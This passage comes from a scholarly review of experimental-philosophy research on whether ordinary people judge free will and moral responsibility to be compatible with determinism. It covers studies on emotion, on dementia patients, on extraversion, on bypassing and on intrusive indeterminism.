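Nichols and Knobe argue that probably none of the students who judged Mark felt very strongly about his fraud, so their answers should show how they judge responsibility when nothing interferes. Determinism evidently mattered a great deal to them. The students who judged Bill presumably had the same criteria, but most of those in Universe A still held him responsible. Nichols and Knobe infer that emotion skewed their judgement. They also conclude that concreteness alone does not produce compatibilist answers, since the question about Mark was as concrete as the question about Bill.

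The answers about Bill are also awkward for the other two models. In Universe B, 95 per cent of students said that Bill, a serial rapist, could be fully responsible, but only 64 per cent said so in the deterministic Universe A. On the performance error model, the remaining students in Universe A said no because their anger was not strong enough to stop them applying their theory. The affective and concrete competence models offer no such explanation, because on both determinism should not have mattered.

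Nichols and Knobe thought that no single experiment could settle whether emotion is part of people's competence or distorts it, and that an answer would require a better understanding of the role of emotion in moral judgement generally.

### Other differences between a rape and a false tax return

Rape is much more serious than tax fraud, and it harms a particular person, whereas tax fraud spreads a small loss across other taxpayers. Either difference might have affected the answers even if emotion played no part. A student could calmly think that Bill deserves blame for what he did to his victim, whatever caused him to do it, and that the same isn't true of Mark. Students may also be less willing to accept excuses for more serious wrongs, or see tax fraud as breaking a different kind of rule, as Kimbrough suggests.

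Nichols and Knobe also did not report any measure of how upset the students were. Kimbrough doubts that a survey question about an invented stranger in an invented universe arouses intense emotion, and suggests measuring emotion with something more objective than a questionnaire, such as heart rate or facial expressions. An experimenter could also keep the crime the same, describing one rape in dry language to some students and in upsetting detail to others, and record how angry each group became. If the angrier group gave more compatibilist answers, neither the gravity of the crime nor the kind of rule broken could explain the difference.

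### The same people judge both men

Feltz, Cokely and Nadelhoffer (2009), in *Natural compatibilism versus natural incompatibilism*, asked the same participants both questions about Universe A. If emotion led people to hold Bill responsible despite their theory, many of them should have blamed Bill and excused Mark. Only 8 per cent gave different answers about the two men. 67 per cent gave incompatibilist answers about both, leaving about a quarter who gave compatibilist answers about both. When the question was about free will, 62 per cent gave incompatibilist answers about both men and 9 per cent gave different answers.

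Cova and Kitano wrote in 2014 that this was the only published paper to have attempted a direct replication, and that it had twice failed to reproduce the original result. However, the result is harder to interpret because participants judged both men, whereas each student in the original experiment judged only one. Someone who judges both can see that they live in the same universe and may want to treat them consistently, or may find it easier to apply the same rule to Bill after excusing Mark.

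A defender of the performance error model could therefore say that comparing the two cases helped people correct their error, and that the corrected answers were incompatibilist. But then the emotion must have been strong enough to override the theory of most students in Utah, yet weak enough for a simple comparison to remove its effect. This is possible, but when Nichols and Knobe asked students to resolve a similar conflict, about half still held Bill responsible.

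The result also counts against Kimbrough's explanation. If people's normal standards allow determinism as an excuse for tax fraud but not for rape, they should readily say so when they see the two crimes side by side, but only about one participant in twelve did.

Feltz and Millan made a similar comparison in their studies of the book that records everyone's decisions in advance. Some participants read that John kills his wife, and others that he cheats on his taxes. They found no reliable difference between the crimes, whether the story was deterministic or fatalistic. In one study, ratings of freedom and responsibility in the deterministic story averaged 5.6 out of 7 across the two crimes, so the typical participant leaned towards a compatibilist answer. Most participants in 2009 had leaned the other way, perhaps because the two teams described determinism in different words. In both sets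 of studies, the crime itself made little difference.

The earliest studies of a deterministic world pointed in the same direction. Nahmias and colleagues found that students attributed free will to Jeremy Hall about as often for his run as for his robbery. Cova and Kitano suggest that students may have been more compatibilist about Jeremy than about the tax cheat because the supercomputer story takes place in our world, while Universe A is imaginary. That would not explain why the robbery drew no more compatibilist answers than the run, which is set in the same world.

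### Thirty studies combined

Any one of these studies might have missed an effect by chance, so Feltz and Cova (2014) pooled the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis, *Moral responsibility and free will*. Each study had to describe determinism, ask about free will or moral responsibility, and vary how much emotion the case was likely to arouse. In a philosophy blog post, *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect*, Feltz asked researchers for unpublished results. Leaving these out would probably have made the effect of emotion look larger than it is. The meta-analysis included 30 published and unpublished studies.

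Feltz and Cova concluded that beliefs in free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". Emotion accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. If about half of all participants gave compatibilist answers, an effect of this size would mean that about 55 per cent gave them after an upsetting case and 45 per cent after a mild one.

The share of variation that a difference explains can also be calculated for the Utah experiments, by dividing the chi-square value by the number of students. The difference between Bill and Mark in Universe A explains 8.07 divided by 44, or 18 per cent, of the variation. The figure below for the fire story assumes that the two groups of students were equal in size.

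| Comparison | Compatibilist answers | Difference | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's fire against the abstract question | 72% against 14% | 58 points | about 34% |
| One-sentence stabbing against the abstract question | 50% against 14% | 36 points | about 15% |
| Rape against tax fraud in Universe A | 64% against 23% | 41 points | about 18% |
| Upsetting against mild cases, 30 studies | roughly 55% against 45% | roughly 10 points | about 1% |

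An effect of about 10 points could explain at most about a sixth of the 58-point gap between answers about the fire and answers to the abstract question. Even for the one-sentence story, it would explain less than a third of the gap.

The small samples help explain why the original difference was so large. With 44 students, the difference between Bill and Mark had to reach nearly 30 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference was about 10 points, an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in ten, and when it did, would overstate it roughly threefold or more. Detecting it reliably would take almost 400 people for each crime. Still, a difference as large as the original 41 points would turn up only about one time in fifty if the true difference were 10. Chance may have greatly inflated Nichols and Knobe's result, or the students in Utah may have distinguished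 between the two crimes more sharply than later participants did.

An average over 30 studies can also hide variation, since emotion might matter more for some crimes or some descriptions of determinism than for others. Clark and colleagues' objection that the mild cases were usually wrongs too also applies to the average, which could miss an effect that even a mild wrong can produce.

Cova, in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, argues from the meta-analysis that emotional bias cannot explain people's compatibilist answers, but that the gap between abstract and concrete questions is robust and needs another explanation. Cova cites Sarkissian and colleagues' survey as a replication of the gap, but the survey did not include the concrete question, so the X-Phi Replicability Project is better evidence. A small effect of emotion suits Cova's view because it removes one reason for dismissing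 compatibilist answers, but it doesn't show that those answers are people's real view. In 2009, most participants gave incompatibilist answers about both a rapist and a tax cheat.

Knobe now describes the conflict in a way that does not depend on emotion. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) reports that an overwhelming majority still say that nobody in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible. In the discussion below the article, Knobe adds that people also have compatibilist intuitions, and that conflicting intuitions are part of what makes something a philosophical problem. One example is the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Hardly anyone has a strong emotional reaction to that puzzle, so if the two conflicts are of the same kind, emotion does not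 produce them.

### What a small effect means for each model

The performance error model loses most of its evidence that emotion causes the error. Anger may still lead some people to give compatibilist answers, but apparently not most of the students who blamed Bill for the fire. Anyone who still thinks those students made an error needs to say what else misled them. The wish to hold wrongdoers responsible may have done so, but it should also have led people to blame Mark in Universe A, and most of the 2009 participants excused him, as the students in Utah had.

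The model's other claim, that people's underlying theory is incompatibilist, does not depend on emotion, so the failed replications do not undermine it. The 2009 answers give it some support, because most participants treated determinism as an excuse for particular men, including one who had committed rape.

If determinism affects judgements of both men about equally, as the failed replications suggest, the affective competence model no longer has to explain why determinism led people to excuse Mark but not Bill. But the model implies that determinism should excuse neither man, and two thirds of the 2009 participants excused both. The model also now has to explain why people judge a rape and a tax fraud so similarly if their verdicts come from their emotional reactions, and it offers no obvious reason. A defender could say that a faint reaction is enough to produce a verdict and that a stronger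 one adds nothing. That would fit the small effect, but it would leave very little difference between this model and an unemotional process that responds to wrongs.

The replications help the concrete competence model most. It implies that people will judge Bill and Mark alike, and the 41-point difference between them was the most serious objection to it. The gap between abstract and concrete questions has survived replication, while the explanation that relied on emotion has not. But the model also implies that people will hold both men responsible. Feltz and Millan's participants tended to do so and the 2009 participants did not, although both groups were judging particular men for particular acts. A process that took no account of determinism would not explain why the two groups' judgements differed.

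## How people with blunted emotion and different personalities answer

The studies that compared a rape with a tax fraud varied the seriousness of the wrong and the kind of rule it broke, as well as the emotion it provoked. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the same crime to people who differ in how strongly they feel about it. If emotion produces the compatibilist answers about Bill, people with blunted emotions should give fewer of them. Researchers have tested this prediction on dementia patients, and have also looked for personality traits associated with compatibilist answers.

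### Learning about emotion from patients

Moral psychologists had already used this method on dilemmas such as whether to push one man under a runaway trolley to save five people. Most people say no. Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001 that emotion produces this refusal, while calmer reasoning favours saving the greater number, which philosophers call the utilitarian answer. If so, people with weak emotions should be more willing to push the man. Mendez and colleagues found this in patients with frontotemporal dementia in 2005, and two teams found it in 2007 in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead needed for normal emotion. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, patients with such damage also sweat less, a sign of weaker arousal, when they consider harming someone personally.

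*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. These patients were more aroused than healthy people during the dilemmas and approved of the utilitarian answer less often.

Thomas Nadelhoffer had suggested that people call a harmful side effect intentional, as in the story of the company chairman, because of an emotional reaction to the person who caused it. In 2006, Liane Young and colleagues gave such stories to patients with prefrontal damage, who answered just as other people did. The researchers concluded that emotion does not produce this tendency.

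Such inferences assume that the patients feel less about the case and that the disease has not changed their judgement in some other way. They also assume that emotion matters when the patients judge the case, not only years earlier, when they learned what to blame people for.

### Testing a shorter story in Paris

In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, and patients become emotionally flat, behave inappropriately and lose insight into their condition. Cova, Bertoux and colleagues wanted to ask such patients about Bill's fire for *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism in patients with behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia* (2012), but thought the original text was too long and complicated for the patients. They removed Universe B, translated the rest into French, and tested it on 20 young adults in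 Paris.

Participants read about both Bill's fire and Mark's tax fraud, and half read about Mark first. They rated from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes") whether each man was morally responsible, deserved blame and deserved punishment. The answers to the three questions were closely related, so the researchers averaged them.

| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
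| Bill's fire | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Mark's tax fraud | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Counting only the story each person read first, Bill scored 2.4 points higher than Mark, a significant difference in the same direction as in Utah. But within each group, the two men's ratings differed by only about a point, which suggests that people adjusted their second rating towards their first. This may help explain why so few participants in the 2009 study, who also judged both men, gave different answers about them.

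The pilot study had no indeterministic universe for comparison. Someone who thinks that tax fraud deserves little punishment in any universe would also rate Mark lower than Bill, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that determinism excuses Mark more.

Women gave higher ratings than men, but the difference was significant only for the tax fraud (5.2 versus 2.7), and just five participants were men. Cova and colleagues note that a defender of the performance error model could say that emotion influences women more. One would then expect a larger difference for the murder than for the tax fraud, although the high ratings for the murder left less room for a difference.

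In a second pilot study, 20 other people read the story about the fire and the one in which a supercomputer predicts Jeremy Hall's bank robbery. Average ratings for both were high, between 5.7 and 6.7. Ratings for the robbery were lowest among people who had just read about the murder, perhaps because the robbery seemed minor by comparison.

### The patients' answers

In the main study, Cova and colleagues questioned 12 patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, 10 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy people. They included the Alzheimer's patients to separate the effects of blunted emotion from those of general mental decline, since mild Alzheimer's largely spares emotion. Everyone rated Bill first and then Jeremy. Most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia also tried to name the emotions on 35 photographed faces, and on average got 47 per cent right,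 an abnormally low score.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any rating. Nobody rated Bill's responsibility or blame below the midpoint of 4, and only one person, a patient with frontotemporal dementia, did so for punishment. For the robbery, the patients with frontotemporal dementia averaged 6.1 and the healthy people 5.8. Three people gave at least one rating below the midpoint, and two of them were healthy.

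In an earlier draft with 26 participants, Cova and colleagues reported a significant difference in how much the groups blamed Bill. Patients with frontotemporal dementia averaged 6.3, while everyone in the other two groups gave the maximum of 7. Cova and colleagues suggested in that draft that emotion might play a relatively small part. After they added six participants, the difference was no longer significant. In both the draft and the published paper, they concluded that researchers should abandon the performance error model.

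### How far the result can be trusted

Comparing 12 people with 10 reliably detects only a very large difference, of about one and a quarter standard deviations. The study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Feltz and Cova later estimated from 30 studies. Ratings near the top of the scale can also hide differences, because two people may both answer 7 even if one is much surer than the other.

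Even so, the result counts against a strong version of the performance error model. If only emotion kept people from applying an incompatibilist theory, most patients who felt little would have excused Bill. None of the 12 did, so probably no more than about a quarter of similar patients would.

This conclusion holds only if the patients felt little about the fire, which Cova and colleagues did not measure. They relied on the diagnosis, the medical examinations and the test with faces, which measured how well patients recognised emotions rather than whether they felt them. Werner, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional reactivity and emotion recognition in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, showed film clips to 28 patients from the wider family of diseases that includes this dementia. The patients reacted to frightening, happy and sad clips about as strongly as healthy people did,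 judging by their reported feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses, but they were worse at recognising fear and sadness in the characters. So a patient who did badly on the test with faces might still have been horrified by the fire.

Other evidence suggests that these patients do feel less. *Screening for Emotional Expression in Frontotemporal Dementia* describes research in which they seldom reported distress and reacted weakly to emotional material. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients' scores on tests with faces were related to how often they gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas, so such tests may measure something that affects moral judgement. However, *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Hua, Sible and colleagues, 2018) notes that while most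 patients become less sensitive to negative emotional cues, some become more sensitive to positive ones.

The patients may also have lost track of the fact that the scenario was deterministic. On a general test of mental function scored out of 30, patients with frontotemporal dementia averaged 25, those with Alzheimer's disease averaged 23, and healthy people averaged 29. A patient who forgot that Bill's decision had to happen would judge him like any other murderer, and the researchers would record a compatibilist answer.

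Cova and colleagues considered whether the patients might simply condemn any obvious wrong. They thought this unlikely because Mendez and colleagues' patients had accepted pushing a man under a trolley. But pushing the man saves five people and Bill's fire saves nobody, so a patient could approve of harm that saves lives and condemn all other harm without considering excuses.

Research on accidents makes this possibility more serious. In two of the 17 studies reviewed by Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, patients with frontotemporal dementia judged accidental harm more severely than healthy people did, and failed attempts to cause harm less severely. The patients seem to have given more weight to the outcome and less to the intention. Bill's fire killed four people, so someone who judged mainly by outcomes would blame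 him whether or not his decision was inevitable.

The patients also did badly on a test of understanding other people's thoughts and intentions. Cova and colleagues reply that this hardly matters, because Bill did intend to kill his family. They add that anyone who holds him responsible because of that intention, even though it was inevitable, is giving a compatibilist reason. This reply seems right as long as the patients understood that his intention was inevitable.

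Cova and colleagues did not ask the patients about a mild crime, or the general question of whether anyone in such a universe could be responsible. If the patients had said no to the general question and still blamed Bill, that would have been good evidence that the conflict does not depend on emotion. Without their answers to that question, it remains possible that they never held an incompatibilist theory, in which case there was nothing for emotion to override.

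### What blunted emotion implies for the models

Cova and colleagues argue against the performance error model, but their result is as much a problem for the affective competence model. If people normally judge a murderer through anger or disgust, patients who feel little emotion should have trouble judging him, or should fall back on their theory and excuse him. But these patients held Bill responsible as readily as anyone else.

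A defender of affective competence could reply that people need emotion mainly to learn whom to blame. The patients' average age was 66, and they had been ill for about three years, so they had decades of normal emotion in which to learn this. Asking psychopaths about determinism would test this reply better, because their emotions are unusual from an early age.

The concrete competence model predicts what Cova and colleagues found, and so do other unemotional accounts, such as Mandelbaum and Ripley's.

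### Extraverts and compatibilist answers

Healthy people also differ in how they respond to wrongs. Extraverts are sociable, and some psychologists think they control their emotional reactions less tightly than other people do. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined 25 studies (eight unpublished, with 2,811 participants across all 25) of whether extraverts give more compatibilist answers.

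In the earliest of these studies (2009), 58 people read that earlier events completely cause every decision, and that a man called John decides to kill his wife so that he can marry his lover. More extraverted people agreed more strongly that John was free and responsible. The other four main personality traits were not significantly linked to their answers.

Across all the studies, Feltz and Cokely found a link of z = 0.19 between extraversion and compatibilist answers, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.24. At low values, z is almost the same as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the more extraverted half of people would give more compatibilist answers than the typical participant, compared with 44 per cent of the less extraverted half.

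The link was slightly stronger for highly emotional acts such as murder (0.22) and weaker, and not significant, for unemotional cases (0.09). This fits the idea that extraverts gave compatibilist answers because they felt more strongly about the crime. But the estimate for unemotional cases could be anything from -0.05 to 0.23, and a rough calculation suggests that the two figures do not differ significantly. Feltz and Cokely also counted the general question of whether free will is compatible with determinism as an unemotional case. Extraverts may therefore be responding to the fact that a question concerns a particular person, whether or not his act upsets them.

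The same two researchers also tested whether emotion influences extraverts more than introverts. In a preliminary online experiment, 127 people read that John either killed his wife or cheated on his taxes, and rated his freedom and responsibility from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.5 for the murder and 3.7 for the tax fraud. The estimated difference between the crimes was about 1.6 points among highly extraverted people and almost zero among introverts.

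If this result holds up, the tiny effect of emotion in Feltz and Cova's meta-analysis may be the average of a substantial effect on some people and none on others. The performance error model could then be true of extraverts but not of introverts. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and when 71 people read the two stories in Spanish, their average ratings for the murder and the tax fraud were almost the same.

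Even a well-established link with extraversion would not show that emotion distorts judgement. Extraverts may be angrier with John, but they may also care more about the social purpose of blame or pay more attention to what he wanted. If they are angrier, their anger could be interfering with an incompatibilist theory, as the performance error model holds, or it could be part of how they normally judge, as the affective competence model holds.

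The link between extraversion and compatibilist answers suggests that these answers partly reflect lasting differences between people, which makes it risky to describe a single competence that everyone shares. But extraversion accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in answers. It also cannot explain the gap between the abstract and concrete answers in Utah, because random assignment should have put about the same proportion of extraverts in both groups.

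## Whether people understand the deterministic scenarios

The dementia patients in Paris may have blamed Bill because they forgot that his decision was inevitable. Healthy participants may misunderstand determinism too, and different mistakes would push their answers in different directions. A reader who thinks that people's wants and decisions make no difference in Universe A has a reason to excuse everyone there that even a compatibilist would accept. A reader who assumes that Bill could have changed his mind at the last moment, even with exactly the same past, is judging him as if he lived in Universe B.

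All three models assume that participants understood the deterministic scenarios. On each model, someone who says that nobody in Universe A could be responsible is expressing an incompatibilist theory, whether or not she uses it in everyday life. But if she misread the description, she may have no such theory.

### Thoughts and neurons on Erta

In 2006, Eddy Nahmias began to suspect that people misunderstand deterministic scenarios, when two descriptions of equally inevitable decisions produced opposite answers. In the study, as Cova describes it, participants read about the Ertans, who live on a planet much like ours. In one version, psychologists have discovered that an Ertan's thoughts, desires and plans completely cause each decision, and that earlier events and the Ertan's situation completely cause these in turn. In the other version, neuroscientists have discovered that processes in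 the Ertan's brain completely cause each decision, and that earlier events and the situation completely cause those processes.

| What causes the Ertans' decisions | They can act of their own free will | They deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% | 77% |
| Processes in the brain | 18% | 19% |

The decisions are equally inevitable in both versions, so inevitability alone cannot explain the difference. Nahmias proposed that participants who read about the brain took the story to mean that the Ertans' thoughts and desires had no effect on what they did, a mistake called bypassing. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks regardless of what the patient wants. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that the patient is not to blame for the kick. So if a participant excuses the Ertans because she thinks all their actions are like that, her answer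 does not show whether she thinks determinism rules out responsibility.

The first row of the table is also a problem for the concrete competence model. The model predicts that people will give incompatibilist answers to general questions. These questions were about Ertans in general, but about three quarters of participants gave compatibilist answers.

### Bypassing in Universe A

Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, use the same idea to explain the gap between the abstract and concrete answers. They think the description of Universe A misleads people into believing that wants and decisions have no effect there. The general question contains nothing to correct this impression, but the story of the fire makes it hard to keep, because Bill wants to be with his secretary, decides that his family is in the way, knows that they cannot escape, and acts accordingly.

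This account does not rely on emotion. It reverses the performance error model by holding that the students who blamed Bill understood the case, while those who answered the general question were mistaken about Universe A. It also fits the lower figure for the one-sentence stabbing, which mentions Bill's motive but none of his planning. The sentences about the rapist and the tax cheat give no motive, which may be one reason most participants in the 2009 replication excused both men. The account does not explain why students in Utah judged the two men so differently, but that difference has not replicated well.

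To test the account, Nahmias and Murray gave some participants the description of Universe A and others a description of a universe that repeatedly starts over from identical conditions. Each description came with either a general question or a particular wrongdoer. Participants then rated their agreement with statements that a person's wants, beliefs and decisions make no difference to what they are caused to do, and that people there have no control over what they do. They also rated whether people could be free, responsible and deserving of blame. The more strongly they agreed with these bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they granted (a correlation of about -0.73).

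### How mediation analysis works

A correlation this strong does not show that bypassing explains why one description produces more incompatibilist answers than another. To investigate this, Nahmias and Murray used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. Suppose 100 people read one story about determinism, another 100 read a different one, and they answer as in this invented example.

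| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Think that wants have no effect | 80, of whom 72 deny responsibility | 30, of whom 27 deny responsibility |
| Think that wants have an effect | 20, of whom 4 deny responsibility | 70, of whom 14 deny responsibility |
| All who deny responsibility | 76 | 41 |

The first story leads 35 more people to deny responsibility. But whichever story people read, 90 per cent of those who think that wants have no effect deny it, and 20 per cent of the others do. Once we know what someone thinks about wants, knowing which story she read does not help us predict her answer, so that belief fully mediates the effect of the story. The mediation would be partial if the story still made some difference among people with the same belief about wants.

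In Nahmias and Murray's data, bypassing accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two general descriptions of determinism. However, this analysis did not directly test the gap between the general question and the question about Bill.

### Which judgement comes first

Mediation analysis assumes a causal order and cannot by itself prove it. Rose and Nichols (2013), in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, give the example that rain and wet roads are each a good sign of the other, but wet roads don't cause rain. Similarly, participants might judge that nobody in Universe A is free, and for that reason agree that people's wants have no effect.

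Sometimes the data fit only one of the two orders. In the invented example the reversed order fails, because even among people who deny responsibility, 95 per cent of those who read the first story think that wants have no effect, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the second. When the two judgements are very closely correlated, as they were in the real study, both orders may pass. Rose and Nichols report that Murray and Nahmias later tested the reversed order on their own data and that it passed too.

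Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study in which 60 people read about both universes and rated the same statements about either Universe A or Universe B. They then measured how well whole causal chains fitted the data. They found a good fit for the chain in which determinism leads people to deny freedom, which leads them to affirm bypassing. The chain that Nahmias and Murray proposed fitted so badly that Rose and Nichols rejected it.

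They still had to explain why anyone who denies that people are free would also say that wants have no effect. They propose that many people think nobody makes decisions in a deterministic universe. If determinism is true, random events have no effect on what people do because there are no random events. Participants may likewise agree that decisions have no effect because they think nobody makes any.

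To test this, Rose and Nichols described a universe in which earlier events cause everything, with a different example for each group.

| Example | Agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Deny that such events happen there |
|---|---|---|
| John decides to have French fries | 4.8 | 47% |
| John adds 39 and 6 | 3.5 | 12% |
| An earthquake knocks over a tree | 2.0 | 0% |

Participants who more readily denied that people make decisions also agreed more with the bypassing statement. Other experiments had already suggested that the mistake, if it is one, is specific to human action. Knobe found that people think a computer's data and programs would still affect what it does in a deterministic universe. A general confusion about determinism should also affect judgements about computers and earthquakes.

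The 47 per cent is strange, though, because the participants had just read that John "decided to have French Fries". They may have been using "decision" for something that determinism rules out, as Rose and Nichols think, or they may not have been reading closely. Rose and Nichols had already excluded 63 of their 158 participants for failing at least one of two easy questions, one of which was whether everything in the universe is random. Since four in ten failed, it is risky to assume that the rest understood everything.

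### What "no effect" means

Björnsson (2014), in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, tested whether people who agree with the bypassing statements really think that wants play no part in causing action. He gave 155 people either the general question or the story about Bill. They rated the bypassing statements and a "throughpass" statement, according to which earlier events cause people's actions by affecting what they believe and want. Anyone who thought that wants were bypassed should have rejected the throughpass statement.

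Most participants (122 of 155) accepted this statement, and those who agreed more with the bypassing statements tended to agree slightly more with it too. Bypassing accounted for only about half of the gap between the abstract and concrete answers, although the margin of error was wide. In Björnsson's second experiment, which compared Universe A with Universe B, it accounted for about a quarter of the difference. That experiment also counted against Rose and Nichols's proposal. Björnsson asked whether people in each universe have beliefs and base their decisions on them, and the data did not fit a causal chain in which participants first deny this and then affirm bypassing.

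Björnsson thinks that participants understood "no effect" to mean "no independent effect". In a long row of falling dominoes, the fifth domino helps knock over the last one, but it only passes on a push that came from elsewhere. Someone who thinks of wants in Universe A this way understands determinism correctly, and if she excuses people for this reason, she is giving a real incompatibilist answer.

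Björnsson and Persson (2013), in *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*, explain why this picture might make people seem less responsible. In their view, people hold someone responsible for an event roughly when they see that person's motives as a significant part of its explanation. What seems significant depends on their point of view. Most people would say that a house burnt down because lightning struck it, while a fire engineer might say that it burnt down because it had no lightning rod. The description of Universe A encourages readers to trace every event back to the beginning of the universe, which makes a person's motives one cause among many. Bill's story returns readers to the everyday explanation that he killed his family because he wanted to be with his secretary.

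This would explain the gap without appealing to emotion or a misunderstanding of determinism. It leaves open which point of view is right for judging responsibility. Björnsson suspects that incompatibilism is a mistake, though a subtler one than bypassing.

### Cova's replies

Cova defends the bypassing account against both objections. To check what the bypassing and throughpass statements measure, he wrote a story in which John, a neuroscientist who needs money, gets his aunt's neighbour, also named Bill, to kill her so that John can inherit. John either takes direct control of Bill's body, implants an irresistible urge to kill, or offers Bill money. Bill hates the aunt in half of the versions and is her friend in the other half. The table gives the average ratings of 499 people across both kinds of version, on a scale from -3 (disagree) to 3 (agree).

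| What John does | Bill is responsible | Bill's wants have no effect | Events worked through Bill's wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls his body | -2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Implants an urge | -1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Pays him | 2.2 | -1.4 | 0.7 |

Participants leaned slightly towards agreeing with the throughpass statement even when John was moving Bill's body for him, and they agreed with it more in the implanted urge case than in the payment case. Cova concludes that the statement does not measure what Björnsson intended. The bypassing ratings make more sense if people took "what Bill wants" to mean what he wants deep down, because an implanted urge is a want that doesn't express who he is. On this reading, a participant can consistently say both that earlier events in Universe A work through people's wants and that what people want has no effect there.

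That participant would still be wrong about determinism, because people in a deterministic universe could act on their deepest values. But the ratings also fit Björnsson's interpretation. An urge that John implanted is not an independent contribution by Bill, so someone who took "no effect" to mean "no independent effect" would also agree with the bypassing statement in this case. Cova's study weakens Björnsson's evidence but does not show that his interpretation is wrong.

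Cova's other reply is that ratings are imperfect measures of what people think, especially when the statements are ambiguous, and that small errors can make a correct causal chain look wrong. In the invented example, beliefs about wants account for the whole effect of the story. Suppose one person in five is recorded as having the opposite belief. Among those recorded as thinking that wants have no effect, 86 per cent of those who read the first story deny responsibility, against 64 per cent of those who read the second. The story then seems to have an effect of its own. If we test the reversed order instead, the gap between the stories is only about 17 points, so the wrong order looks better than the right one.

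Cova did something similar with 200 simulated participants. He built the data so that determinism caused beliefs about bypassing, and these beliefs caused denials of free will. A little random error was enough to make full mediation look partial. When he added more error to the bypassing scores than to the others, the software that Rose and Nichols had used returned the reversed order.

The simulation shows only that error could have misled Rose and Nichols. It also gives reason to trust mediation analysis less, including when the results favour bypassing. A better test is to change what people believe about bypassing and see whether their other answers change too. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tried this by adding to the description of Universe A an explanation that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are among the causes of what they do.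 Participants then granted more freedom and responsibility, as the bypassing account predicts. But the share who affirmed bypassing fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. Murray and Nahmias suspect that the original wording suggests bypassing so strongly that readers were unsure how to reconcile it with the added passage. Rose and Nichols think it more likely that people find determinism without bypassing hard to accept.

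### Adding chance to a determined world

The opposite suspicion is that compatibilist answers come from people who never fully accepted the determinism in the story. Readers fill in details that an author leaves out, and sometimes these contradict the text, as when someone reading about a town without cars pictures a man driving to work. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) think this happens with determinism. Most people believe that human decisions are not determined, and this belief may intrude on their reading of the story.

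The researchers gave 1,296 people either the supercomputer story or the story of the universe that keeps starting again. Some stories described people in general, and others described one agent who robs a bank or saves a child. In half of them the agent was a robot. Nearly everyone could repeat what the story said about determinism, and the researchers excluded the few who could not. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100, on which only 0 was consistent with the story, to rate how likely the agent was to do something different from what the computer had predicted, or from what happened each time before.

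In Cova's reanalysis of the stories about humans, only 47 per cent of participants answered 0 when asked about one agent, and only 32 per cent when asked about people in general. Participants who left some chance of acting otherwise attributed more free will. Nadelhoffer and colleagues infer that many apparent compatibilists were judging an agent they imagined could have done otherwise.

Participants allowed for less chance when the agent was a robot, which suggests the intruding belief is specifically about human beings. Two thirds of all participants also thought the scenarios were impossible, and people may reason badly about what could happen in a world they think could not exist.

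Cova then looked separately at the participants who had answered 0. The table shows how many in each group agreed that the agent, or people in general, could be fully morally responsible.

| Question | Those who left no chance | Those who left some chance |
|---|---|---|
| About one agent | 62% of 212 | 79% of 238 |
| About people in general | 41% of 70 | 82% of 148 |

A clear majority of people who kept the determinism in mind still held the particular agent responsible. Cova takes this to show that intruding beliefs raise the share of compatibilist answers but do not account for all of them. The conclusion depends on asking about responsibility, because only 48 per cent of the same people agreed that the agent acted of his own free will. Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, report that ordinary people do not treat free will as necessary for responsibility,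 so answers to one question cannot simply be used as answers to the other.

Sorting people by their answers about chance can also mislead. Nadelhoffer and colleagues' mediation analysis suggests that people first judge whether the agent is free and then decide how much chance to allow him. If so, the group that answered 0 underrepresents people who think the agent is free, and 62 per cent may be an underestimate. The slider is also a strict test, since someone who stopped at 2 counts as having imported chance.

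Among all participants in the table, about 71 per cent held the particular agent responsible and about 69 per cent thought that people in general could be, so there was hardly any gap between the concrete and abstract questions. Among those who left no chance, the gap was 21 points, with a margin of error of about 13 either way. Intruding beliefs therefore cannot have produced the gap, and if anything they hid it. The 21-point gap is still far smaller than the 58 points in Utah, which suggests that the wording about Universe A contributed a good deal to the Utah result, as Nahmias and Murray suspected.

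Cova also doubts that most people think of human action as undetermined. In a survey that was still unpublished when he described it, he and Giraud asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine living in a time loop, in which the same stretch of time keeps repeating. Of the volunteers, 72.5 per cent said that the people around them would always act in the same way unless they themselves intervened. Within this group, 91 per cent held a man who murdered his neighbour in every repetition morally responsible, and 79 per cent said that he acted freely. However, the volunteers may have been following a convention from films, in which everyone except the hero repeats the day exactly, without thinking that the past made each act inevitable.

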